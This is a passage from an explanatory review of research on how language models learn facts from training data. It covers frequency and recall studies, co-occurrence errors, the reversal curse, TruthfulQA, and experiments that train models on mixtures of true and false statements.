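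In the swapped corpus, people wrote "father" about fathers, and a program later replaced the word with "mother". Each "mother" in the text therefore began as a reference to a father. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) discusses a word's relations to other words as another possible source of meaning, and the program swapped those too. So the objection seems right about the corpus's own language. Someone who asked the question in ordinary English would still get an answer that is false in English, but the cause would be a mismatch between the two languages, and the model's picture of families could be sound.

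The objection does not apply to the other two corpora. Where someone has only added copies of "A mother is a man", every other text uses "mother" as English speakers do, and the word keeps its usual history, so the added sentence is plainly false. Repeating it does not create a new use of the word, as a determined defender of meaning as use might argue, because the copies never apply "mother" to anybody, while the rest of the corpus still applies it to women with children. The objection is even weaker against the false claims about Irène Joliot-Curie, which are false only if "mother" has its ordinary sense. A model that repeats them is like Luke in having a wrong belief about the right person, if models can be said to have beliefs at all.

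Some philosophers do not accept that a model's words refer to anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues, in reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, that externalism alone does not show that a model's words refer. On the account of names that Mandelkern and Linzen use, a person who learns a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for, and a model may have no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection. They think at most a slight, implicit intention is needed, like a small child's, and they leave open whether a model has one. The dispute matters much more for whether a model can be mistaken than for whether false text can change its output. Either way, an English speaker who reads "a mother is a man" in that output will take it as a false English sentence.

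## Counts of facts in real training data compared with recall

A few developers publish their models' training text, so researchers can count how often a fact appears in it and compare the count with the model's answers. Almost all of this evidence concerns particular facts, because general facts such as "a mother is a woman" are conveyed in too many kinds of sentence to count easily.

### How researchers count a fact

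Researchers usually estimate how often a fact appears in training data by counting the documents that mention both its subject and the answer, because people can word a fact in too many ways to count every statement of it. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they count documents that mention both Dante and Florence, assuming that such documents will often state how the two are connected.

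The method that needs the least computation searches for the names as strings of characters. It misses documents that use another name or a pronoun, and it wrongly counts documents in which the same string means something else. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that writers also call "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". Searching for all these names finds more text about the team, but also text about the city of Buffalo.

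Entity linking deals with part of this problem by matching each name to a particular person, place or thing, so the team and the city get separate counts. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, applied it to 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then read one of the counted documents for each of 300 trivia questions. Only 33 per cent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27 per cent contained some relevant information, and the rest contained none.

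Gottesman and colleagues also used coreference resolution, which works out what expressions such as "their" and "the team" refer to. They annotated English Wikipedia this way and trained 12 small models on it. More than 97 per cent of the passages their search returned were relevant, even when it returned many, while string searches fell as low as 27 per cent. This could matter a lot for family facts, because an article may name an actor's mother once and then call her "she" or "his mother" for several paragraphs. But the method needs a lot of computing power. The annotation took five days on eight high-end processors, for a corpus less than a thousandth the size of the one used to train OLMo 2, a family of open models.

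All of these methods count how often two names appear together, regardless of what the document says about them. "Dante was born in Florence", "Dante was not born in Florence" and "Dante left Florence" would each add one to the count. The counts therefore can't measure how often a particular claim is made or separate true statements from false ones.

### Recall rises with the count

Kandpal and colleagues compared their counts with models' answers to questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The largest model, BLOOM-176B from 2022, answered about 25 per cent correctly when its corpus had around 10 relevant documents, meaning ones that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and more than 55 per cent when it had around 10,000. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number that mentioned only one no longer predicted accuracy.

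Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. On a second set of questions, people did best on those with the fewest relevant documents. These people had the background text in front of them, so the result shows that the questions were clear, not that the facts would be easy to remember.

A retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues gives better evidence that relevant training text causes correct answers. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, about 30 per cent of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had originally had few. The second model also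 had 30 per cent fewer training steps and was slightly worse overall, which may explain a small part of the drop.

Later studies have found the same pattern in newer models. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how well OLMo-7B, an open model, recalled 1,197 facts in 12 languages with string counts from Dolma, its training corpus. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's count and the probability of recall was weak after 41 billion tokens of training, had reached 0.95 by 125 billion, and was 0.93 after about 1.7 trillion.

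Even a correlation this high is a limited guide to whether a model will recall a single fact. Each fact is either recalled or not, so the probability of recall has to be calculated over groups of facts with similar counts, and averaging over a group hides the exceptions within it. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict recall of single facts, using the rule that a model recalls a fact if its count passes some threshold. The best threshold for English was 108 documents, and the rule was right 82 per cent of the time. But the model recalled roughly 80 per cent of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have been right almost as often.

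The model recalled some facts in Catalan and other languages even though they were rare in those languages. Liu and colleagues trace most of these exceptions to the same facts being common in English. This transfer was limited and mostly involved names, but it suggests that a false claim spread in one language might compete with true text in another.

On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity, Gottesman and colleagues' models answered 7.4 per cent correctly overall, but 66 per cent when the subject and answer often appeared together in the training text. OLMo-1B, an open model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 10.4 per cent overall and also 66 per cent on the common facts. Gottesman and colleagues also found that models learned facts better when the text named people and things explicitly. During training, their models both learned and forgot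 common facts more often than rare ones.

### A study of 38 models

The widest recent comparison uses scholarly references instead of trivia. For *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913 in total. An automated service checked whether each reference existed and had the right title, authors, year and other details, and another language model judged its relevance. The product of the two scores measured quality from 0 to 1.

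For 16 models of known size, they fitted the equation

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Together, size and topic frequency explained 60 per cent of the variance in quality. Size alone accounted for 42.1 per cent, and topic frequency added another 17.8.

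The fitted values were 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β, so a tenfold increase in the number of works (S) has about 0.31 times the effect of a tenfold increase in the number of parameters (P). Since 10 to the power 0.31 is about 2, a model would need roughly twice as many parameters to do as well on a topic with a tenth as many works. Even very large models did poorly on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works.

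That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of frequency, because the models selected which references to give. A model could list the ten works on climate change that appeared most often in its training data, but it had to recall nearly a third of everything written on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues also had no access to the training corpora, so they used the number of works in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, as a substitute for S. They acknowledge that S also reflects how many separate facts a topic contains, and that their study is correlational. One of them co-founded the service that checked the references. The others compared its results with human ratings and found no case in which it accepted a fabricated reference as real.

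When a model hasn't stored the right details, it often substitutes something common. Among the smallest models, Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used "Smith" as an author's surname in all 24 topics. A reader who sees only the answer might conclude that false text had outweighed true text.

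### A frequent companion in place of the answer

If common words fill gaps in the corpus, they might also replace facts it contains. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in 32 models of the BERT type, an older design that fills in a missing word. Such a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago" because that city appears most often with his name, regardless of the word "born".

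Retraining the models on altered text would have cost too much, so the researchers estimated the effect from existing data. For each subject, they compared its most frequent companion word with the next most frequent. They also sorted the pairs into five groups by how often the two words appeared in the same sentence, so that a difference in raw counts would not pass for the effect of being the top companion. They then averaged over the groups:

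P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over the groups z.

Here X indicates whether a word is the one that appears most often with the subject, Y indicates whether the model predicts that word, and Z is the group. The notation do(X) means setting X by intervention, as in an experiment. The estimated effect is the difference between the result when X is true and the result when X is false.

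For BERT-base, being the top companion raised the chance that the model would predict a word by about 18.5 percentage points. The companion was often the wrong answer, because many of the prompts asked for something else. For example, one of the models completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". A model that always gave the right answer would have shown an effect of only 0.2 points. Having the exact sentence in the corpus had an effect of only 3 points. This is a reason to doubt that one copy of "a mother is a man" would change a model's answers much, although we can't infer from it what thousands of copies would do.

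The effect was nearly 58 points for capitals and manufacturers but only about 2 for places of birth, the category that includes the Obama example. The estimates depend on the assumption that nothing outside the data affected both the word counts and the predictions. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable.

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, came closer to showing frequency overriding truth. They tested four open models, the largest of which was GPT-J 6B, and counted how many documents in the models' training corpus contained both the subject and each possible answer. In these errors by GPT-J 6B, the numbers in brackets are the counts:

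| Question | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Tim Mitchell born? | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Where did Yutaka Abe die? | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Where was *La Promesse* created? | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Who owns Bell Labs? | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

In 38 per cent of GPT-J 6B's errors, its answer appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. The proportion rose to 95 per cent when the correct answer hardly ever appeared with the subject. That increase is unsurprising on its own, because almost any wrong answer will appear more often than a right answer that hardly ever does. But the model's wrong answers for these facts weren't arbitrary. On average, each had a probability of 0.26 of appearing in a document about the subject, compared with 0.01 for the right answer.

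Kang and Choi also found that a program that always picked the answer appearing most often with the subject, from a list of answers of the right type, was correct about 60 per cent of the time, as often as GPT-J 6B with the same list. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 too, using the same counts as a rough substitute for those models' unpublished corpora, and accuracy was again lower for subjects and answers that appeared together less often. But they analysed the wrong answers only for GPT-J 6B, so we don't know how often the larger models chose a wrong answer because it appeared often with the subject.

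Unlike the error in the argument about mothers, these errors can occur even if the corpus contains no false claims. A document can mention Tim Mitchell and London without stating that he was born there. In their slides on the work, Kang and Choi give an invented example in which a model names Hillary as Barack Obama's wife because her name appears with his more often than Michelle's does. A model could make this mistake even if no document said that Barack and Hillary were married.

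The frequency with which terms appear in the same documents is less likely to produce a wrong answer about what a mother is. Many documents that mention a mother also mention a man, often her husband or son, but assistants still answer that a mother is a woman, so these counts can't be the only thing that determines their answers.

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) argues that when a model learns new facts from ordinary narrative text, it tends to learn which words appear together and not how they are related. The two kinds of learning seem to affect different parts of the network. Resetting the upper layers after training removed much of what the model had learned about word pairs and helped it learn the relation. The study covered only facts added to models after their main training, so it may not describe how a model first learns about families.

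### Naming a parent and naming the child

The best-known test of recall about families shows that word order matters as well as how often a fact appears. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb. It succeeded 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it each parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

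The 79 per cent covers all the parents GPT-4 was asked about, whereas the 33 per cent covers only the pairs it had already got right in the first direction. So GPT-4 failed on the reverse question for two thirds of the parents it could name. Some of those failures may have been refusals, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives the reply to the question about Pfeiffer as an apology that it did not have that information. Berglund and colleagues therefore tested base models from the Llama 1 family, which had not been trained this way. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child.

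In another experiment, GPT-4 generated names and descriptions of fictitious celebrities, and the researchers paired them at random so that no model could have seen the pairs before. Some facts always had the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others always had the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that after further training on these sentences, models tested in the opposite order were no more likely to produce the correct name than a random word.

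A document that names both Tom Cruise and his mother adds one to the count for the pair, whichever of the two a later question asks about. The count is therefore the same in both directions, but recall is very different, which any simple account based on counting has trouble explaining.

Later work tried to remove the difference by changing how models train. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes it in part to the training objective, since an ordinary model predicts each token only from the earlier ones. Its method, BICO, raised accuracy by about 70 percentage points on one reversal task. *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) cuts training sentences into meaningful pieces and gives the model those pieces in several orders. It also includes a prompt whose example answers state each fact in both directions: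 "Elon Musk's mother is Maye Musk. Maye Musk is Elon Musk's mother."

These remedies suggest that models can learn both directions if they are trained on both. The 2026 survey still lists the reversal curse as a failure of language models, but its example is GPT-4's old answer about Tom Cruise, which is poor evidence about current systems. An assistant with retrieval can also look up the parent's name.

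If the same holds for false text, its effect would depend on the order in which it names the two people. Many pages stating "Tom Cruise's mother is Anna Nowak" might change the model's answer when asked who Cruise's mother is, without making it name Cruise when asked who Anna Nowak's son is. A test that asked only one of these questions would then overstate or understate the false text's effect.

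### How much of the gap is frequency

Tom Cruise's name appears in far more documents than his mother's, so reversing the question in the celebrity test changes both the relation, from mother to son, and the fame of the name it starts from. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, tried to isolate the effect of fame by using relations that read the same in both directions, such as sibling or spouse. They counted how often each name appeared in Dolma, then asked OLMo 2 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona and whether Raul has a sibling named Diego.

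For married couples in which one name appeared more than 100,000 times, the 32-billion-parameter model recognised these proportions of the marriages:

| Occurrences of the rarer name | Famous name first | Rarer name first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |

When both names appeared more than 100,000 times, the model recognised 66.6 per cent of the marriages in one order and 67.3 per cent in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same happened with siblings, twin towns and neighbouring places. In this test, the order mattered mainly when one name was much rarer than the other.

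The experiment with fictitious celebrities suggests that the reversal curse is not simply a matter of frequency. Neither the names nor the descriptions were established in the training text, and the models still failed when the order changed. He and colleagues propose an explanation that fits both results. Writers tend to make a famous person the subject of a sentence, and the subject usually comes first in English. A corpus therefore contains many sentences that name Diego before Raul and few in the reverse order. If that is right, word order in training causes the failure, and the difference in fame largely determines which order the model has seen.

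We can't tell from He and colleagues' results how much of the gap between 79 and 33 per cent comes from fame, because they didn't test parents and children, and saying yes to a name is easier than producing it. Naming a parent's child can also be harder than naming a child's parent for reasons unrelated to training, since a mother may have several children but a person usually has one mother. The marriages in the yes-or-no results were also all real, so a model that was just more likely to say yes to questions beginning with a famous name would have produced much the same figures.

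### Popular misconceptions

The argument about mothers concerns false statements that are common, while almost everything so far concerns true facts that are rare. The closest match in ordinary text is a popular misconception. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published an early test of these in 2021, called TruthfulQA, which Joshi and colleagues used in their work on personas. It has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and superstition. The best model tested answered 58 per cent truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. TruthfulQA is cited by He and colleagues as evidence that models were unreliable on prompts about conspiracy theories.

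The largest models were generally the least truthful. We would expect this if the errors came from the training text, because a model that predicts text better would reproduce common mistakes more faithfully. For rare facts, by contrast, Smith and colleagues and Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models did better.

TruthfulQA is weak evidence about claim frequency. It uses questions written to elicit false answers from GPT-3 and excludes many that GPT-3 answered correctly, which lowered that model's score. It also doesn't count how often each misconception appears in a corpus, or how often a page mentions it only to correct it. A page explaining that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis still puts "knuckles" and "arthritis" together, so some errors might come from words appearing together rather than from false claims outnumbering true ones.

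The 2021 scores are also a poor guide to current assistants because, as Kalai and colleagues noted, post-training reduces some of these errors. Post-training does not change the corpus, so a misconception may remain common in the text after the assistant stops repeating it. Even a very high score from a 2025 or 2026 model would be hard to interpret, because the TruthfulQA questions and answers have been online for years and the model may have learned them directly.

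### Missing facts and outvoted facts

The argument about mothers depends on what happens when false statements of a fact become more numerous in a corpus that still contains many true ones. Studies of real corpora mostly measure what happens when true statements are rare, and they don't count false statements separately.

If the corpus states a fact five times and never contradicts it, n is 5 and m is 0. An ideal model following the formula m/(n + m) would give no probability to a false answer. Real models often get such facts wrong, so their errors can't come from a majority of false statements. Training has not stored the fact well enough for the model to recall it, and the model produces something plausible instead. Accuracy can therefore correlate very strongly with n even if false statements never outnumber true ones.

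Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment shows that removing documents about a fact causes worse recall, but it doesn't close this gap because they added no documents that contradicted the facts. A model that can't name Dante's birthplace when the relevant pages are removed from its training data might still name it correctly if those pages were kept and ten times as many placing his birth in Rome were added.

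In 38 per cent of the errors that Kang and Choi report, a more frequent word displaced a correct answer that was also in the corpus. For example, the model named Google instead of Nokia as the owner of Bell Labs, although Bell Labs and Nokia appeared together in 1,744 documents. This shows a preference for a familiar name, but not necessarily for a frequent claim, because the documents that mentioned Bell Labs and Google need not have said who owned Bell Labs. Word frequency does not explain the other 62 per cent of errors, in which the model's answer was no more frequent than the correct one.

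A study of real text could directly test whether more frequent false claims override true ones by counting true and false statements of the same fact separately. It would need facts that people often disagree about, such as disputed birthplaces or popular misconceptions, and a program that could distinguish a claim from its denial. People hardly ever write that a mother is a man, so researchers have to write such statements themselves to test what happens when they outnumber true ones.

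## Models trained on known mixtures of true and false statements

Researchers can measure what happens when false statements outnumber true ones by writing the training text themselves, so that they know exactly how many statements of each kind a model has learned from. They usually invent the facts too. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses made-up names, such as Hoibalbali, the cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, because the frequency of a real fact in a modern corpus is hard to estimate, even with access to all the text. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses biographies of invented people, in which no fact follows from the others.

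Atomic facts make an experiment easier to interpret, but they are more like particular facts than like the definitional fact that a mother is a woman, which follows from a lot of other text. Mathematics is closer to the definitional fact in this respect, because one rule connects thousands of answers.

### Mathematics problems with right and wrong solutions

In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems, many with wrong solutions. A program generated problems in arithmetic, factorisation, equation solving and differentiation, each with a step-by-step solution. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15.

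In some corpora the wrong solutions were scattered falsehoods. The program made one plausible slip at a random step, so the example might end in 2x + 11, and a similar problem would contain a different slip. In other corpora the wrong solutions were coherent falsehoods, because the program applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type. One such rule was a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 in the example. Anyone who had learned this rule could predict the wrong answer to a new problem.

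The main corpus contained 5,000 problems, each with one correct solution and one wrong one, and nothing in a problem indicated which would follow. A model that only matched frequencies would therefore give half its probability to the correct solution. To test this, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the program could have produced for a problem and calculated the correct solution's share of the probability:

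share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

Pure frequency matching gives a share of exactly 50 per cent. A higher share means the model assigns the correct solution more probability than its frequency can explain.

When the errors in the false solutions were scattered, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution the higher probability in 59.0 per cent of comparisons. When the errors were coherent, the share was between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent across four model sizes, so the correct solution had no advantage. The small shortfall below 50 per cent isn't evidence that falsehood itself raised a solution's probability, because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and strings with fewer characters to predict tend to get higher probabilities. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7 and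 49.3 per cent.

In a second corpus, each problem appeared with either a correct solution or a wrong one, but not both. The correct solution's share was as follows:

| Model's parameters | Scattered errors, main corpus | Scattered errors, second corpus | Coherent errors, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
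| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

Small models probably score low on the main corpus because they are poor at mathematics. A model that can't solve a problem gives some probability to wrong solutions even if its training text contained none. In a check on text without any false rule, models with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct solution a probability of only 64.1 per cent against 18 possible wrong ones, while those with 86 million gave it 99.7 per cent. Still, both corpora show an advantage for the correct solution at only one of these four sizes, 86 million.

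Krestnikov then trained models of a newer design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on problems that weren't in their training text. The correct solution's share was 54.5 to 56.8 per cent against scattered errors and 49.3 to 50.7 per cent against coherent ones. So the contrast persisted when the models became about 35 times larger, but the advantage over scattered errors didn't grow.

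The contrast probably arises because a rule learned from one problem helps a model predict the solutions to many others, whereas a random error doesn't help it predict anything else. The correct rules and a coherent false rule both help in this way, so neither has an advantage over the other. Krestnikov originally described the effect as compression, since a model can store one rule in less space than thousands of exceptions. He now treats this as an interpretation, as his experiments didn't measure compression.

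### Why comparing two answers exaggerates the preference for truth

A simpler test compares the probabilities a model assigns to the correct solution and to one wrong solution of the same problem. Krestnikov used it in the first version of his preprint, in March 2026, and reported that models gave the correct solution the higher probability in 83.1 per cent of pairs when scattered errors made up half the training text.

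The test is misleading when a problem has several possible wrong solutions. In the second corpus, problems had about 5.5 wrong solutions on average. A model that only matched frequencies would give 50 per cent to the correct solution and, if the errors were equally common, about 9 per cent to each wrong one. The correct solution would then be the more probable one in every comparison, even though the wrong solutions together were just as probable. The same splitting occurs when false statements about mothers are divided between "man", "male" and "father".

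On the second corpus, for example, the smallest models, with 3.5 million parameters, preferred the correct solution in 76.3 per cent of pairs, but its share of the total probability was 50.2 per cent. On the main corpus, the models with 86 million parameters preferred it in 87.4 per cent of pairs, with a share of 59.0 per cent. The splitting effect can't inflate the results for coherent errors, because each problem then has only one wrong solution.

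Krestnikov also let the models write their own solutions with greedy decoding. This test is closer to how people use a model, but splitting can affect it too. The largest of the four original sizes solved 52.8 per cent of problems after training with scattered errors and 35.5 per cent after training with coherent ones. None of the models at this size solved the multi-step arithmetic problems, so the difference comes entirely from the other three problem types.

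### When false solutions outnumber correct ones

The argument about mothers depends on what happens as the proportion of false text increases. Krestnikov varied it for coherent errors in the second corpus, using models with 3.5 million parameters:

| Correct to false solutions | Pairs in which the model preferred the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 52.8% |
| 40 to 60 | 72.2% |
| 30 to 70 | 85.3% |
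| 20 to 80 | 90.4% |

This is probably the closest published result to the thought experiment. As the false rule became more common in the training text, models adopted it in more cases, and the correct rule had no visible advantage from being true.

The change was more gradual than in an ideal model, which would prefer the false solution in every pair once the false rule had a majority. When the false rule had a 60 per cent majority, the trained models preferred the false solution in only 72 per cent of pairs, presumably because their estimates of the rule's share varied between problems and sometimes fell below one half. Larger models might switch more sharply, but Krestnikov reports results at these ratios only for the smallest size.

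To test scattered errors, he added more wrong solutions to each problem in the main corpus and trained models with 86 million parameters. With two wrong solutions for each correct one, the correct solution's share was 44.9 per cent, compared with the 33.3 per cent that frequency matching would give. With four, its share was 36.1 per cent, compared with 20 per cent. This advantage over frequency shrank but remained when he compared only solutions of equal length. He did only two training runs for each ratio.

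### What makes a false rule hard to filter out

The experiments suggest that false statements count as "coherent" if the model can predict them, even if they don't form a sensible alternative picture of the world.

In one corpus, the false rules made every sum one too large and every difference two too small. These rules contradict each other, because adding a number and then subtracting it no longer gives the original number. But the results of each rule were easy to predict, and the smallest models preferred the correct solution to the false one in only 49.0 per cent of pairs.

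Another experiment varied the predictability of the false answers more directly. Each false answer to a multiplication problem was the correct answer plus a number from a fixed table of ten, and one digit in the problem determined which number. The models could learn this pattern at least partly, and at 474 million parameters the correct answer's share was 43.4 per cent. When the choice of false answer depended on all the numbers in the problem, in a way that no model learned, the share was 54.8 per cent. Both sets of errors followed a fixed rule, but only the rule that was too difficult for the models to learn had the same effect as random errors.

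The 43.4 per cent share counts all the wrong answers the models might give, so it doesn't necessarily mean that they preferred the false system. The correct answer still had 65.1 per cent of the probability when compared only with the false answer that the rule specified. Krestnikov also couldn't tell a shift towards falsehood from lower confidence in the correct answer.

Krestnikov ran a separate set of tests with false rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. Against rules with one constant, the correct answer's share was 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and higher in the smaller models. This goes against the general pattern. A false rule can't be simpler than one with a single constant, so the correct answer should have gained no advantage over it. Krestnikov can't say which property of a false rule decides whether the correct answer gains an advantage.

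### Wikipedia with swapped names

Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with the names of people, places and other things replaced. For coherent falsehood, he used the same replacements throughout. If "Paris" became "Oslo" in one altered paragraph, for example, it did so in all the others. For scattered falsehood, he chose the replacements at random each time.

With fixed replacements, models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters preferred the original version of a new paragraph in 45.9 to 48.7 per cent of pairs. A model with no preference would score 50 per cent, because each paragraph had only one possible false version. These models, too, seem to have filtered out none of the consistent falsehoods.

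The models preferred the original to versions with randomly replaced names in 69.5 to 71.5 per cent of pairs. A model that only matched frequencies would have preferred the original nearly every time, because a typical paragraph had eight names to replace and so an enormous number of possible false versions, each extremely unlikely. The result is therefore not good evidence that the models prefer truth, and Krestnikov draws no conclusion from it.

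The fixed replacements come closest in this work to the swapped corpus, in which a program exchanges "mother" and "father" everywhere. But Krestnikov's corpus mixed altered and unaltered paragraphs equally, so it shows how a model treats two competing versions of the same text. The replacements also changed only names and did not change the meanings of ordinary words.

### Withdrawn claims and other limits

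Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version after running further controls. The first was that the preference for truth grows steadily as the false system takes longer to describe. When he increased the number of false rules from one to ten, the share of pairs in which models preferred the correct solution rose from 46.6 to 88.3 per cent, but the correct solution's share of the total probability fell from 47.9 to 38.7 per cent. The apparent gain arose because the probability of false solutions was split among more rules. He also withdrew the claim that coherent errors do better than their frequency would predict, which was an effect of their length, and the claim that the advantage over scattered errors appears at every model size.

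The remaining results need independent replication. Krestnikov is the sole author of the preprint, although he released his code and reports more than 500 training runs. The scattered-error result is less certain than the coherent one, because the effect is modest and varies with the model's size and perhaps its design. A 413-million-parameter model of the older GPT-2 design gave the correct answer a share of only 51.2 per cent, too close to 50 to count as an advantage. Even his largest models are tiny compared with those behind current assistants, and he makes no claims about commercial systems. Nearly all the clean measurements come from mathematics, where a program can list every possible error.

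### Many writers who make different mistakes

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also studied scattered falsehood, using invented facts, in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They kept the structure of a real database of facts but replaced its names with fictional ones. They simulated writers who were each right about only some of the facts. Where a writer was wrong, the program substituted another name of the same type, such as one country for another. The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 10 million short texts by these writers and asked it to complete the facts.

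When there were 100 writers and each was right about only 20 per cent of the facts, the model completed over 80 per cent of them correctly with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. About 20 writers gave the right answer to any one question and the other 80 gave a variety of wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common. With sampling, which picks words in proportion to their probability, accuracy stayed close to 20 per cent because the model had learned roughly the proportions in the text.

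*Transcendence* (2024) earlier reported a similar result in chess. It also reported that a simple classifier trained on labels from many imperfect experts outperformed those experts when they were diverse and the temperature was low.

The result depends on the writers making independent mistakes. If all 80 mistaken writers had given the same wrong answer, that answer would have been four times as common as the right one, and greedy decoding would have produced it. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so real errors are seldom independent.

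The researchers also tested whether a model could do better than its sources when writers know different subjects and write mostly about what they know. With enough such writers, a model could answer accurately even when each of them knew only a small fraction of the facts. Someone mistaken about lead poisoning may write little about it, so the mistake would appear less often in the training text. This would help less with facts about mothers, since nearly everyone writes about their mother.

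### Formal style against casual style

Conflicting statements in real text usually also differ in style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether style affects which statement a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of details, including date of birth, place of birth and university. For each person, five biographies in one style stated the first set and five in another style stated the second. The researchers then trained Llama 2 7B, an open model released in 2023, on these texts and measured which details the model gave higher probability.

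| Styles compared | Cases in which the first was more likely |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |

With equal numbers of biographies, the model slightly favoured the more formal version. It still preferred newspapers to novels when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so it wasn't just matching the style of the prompt. The preference for newspapers over social media was stronger in larger models of the Pythia family. Preferences also varied by type of detail. The model favoured the newspaper's version over the novel's for 80.1 per cent of birth dates but only 55.0 per cent of employers.

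Li and colleagues propose that models come to favour a style because texts in that style tend to agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they began some biographies with the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For one set of people, other biographies in a neutral style supported one group's version more often than the other's. For a second set of people, each group's version appeared only once and no other text supported either. The model still favoured the group that had more support in the first set when it was tested on the second. When the neutral biographies supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference.

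The same method removed the preference for newspapers over novels when the additional training text supported the two styles equally, and reversed it when the text supported novels nine times as often as newspapers. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments with source tags, models also learned more from sources that had agreed with other training text.

Li and colleagues gave both versions of each tested fact the same number of biographies and varied only how well each style agreed with text about other people, so their results don't show what happens when the less formal version is more common. They also did this additional training on a finished base model and used only synthetic biographies. Going by these results, false claims on a forum may have somewhat less effect than the same number of true statements in newspapers, but the newspapers' formality would not keep a model from learning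 the false claims if the rest of the corpus agreed with the forum.

### Where the conflict appears inside a model

These experiments all measured what models produce after learning contradictory facts, whereas Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for the contradiction inside the model. They further trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on Wikipedia-style biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had two biographies that were identical except for one detail, their university or their employer. The other half had no conflicting biographies. The researchers also trained a "clean" version of each model without the conflicting second biographies.

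A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's output. Researchers can repeat this at each layer to see how a prediction develops.

Given an unfinished sentence such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", both the conflicted and clean versions of GPT-2 XL grew more confident in a prediction through most of the model's 48 layers. In the last eight or so, the clean version continued towards a single answer, while the conflicted version shifted probability to competing answers. Pham and colleagues found the same pattern in the other three models.

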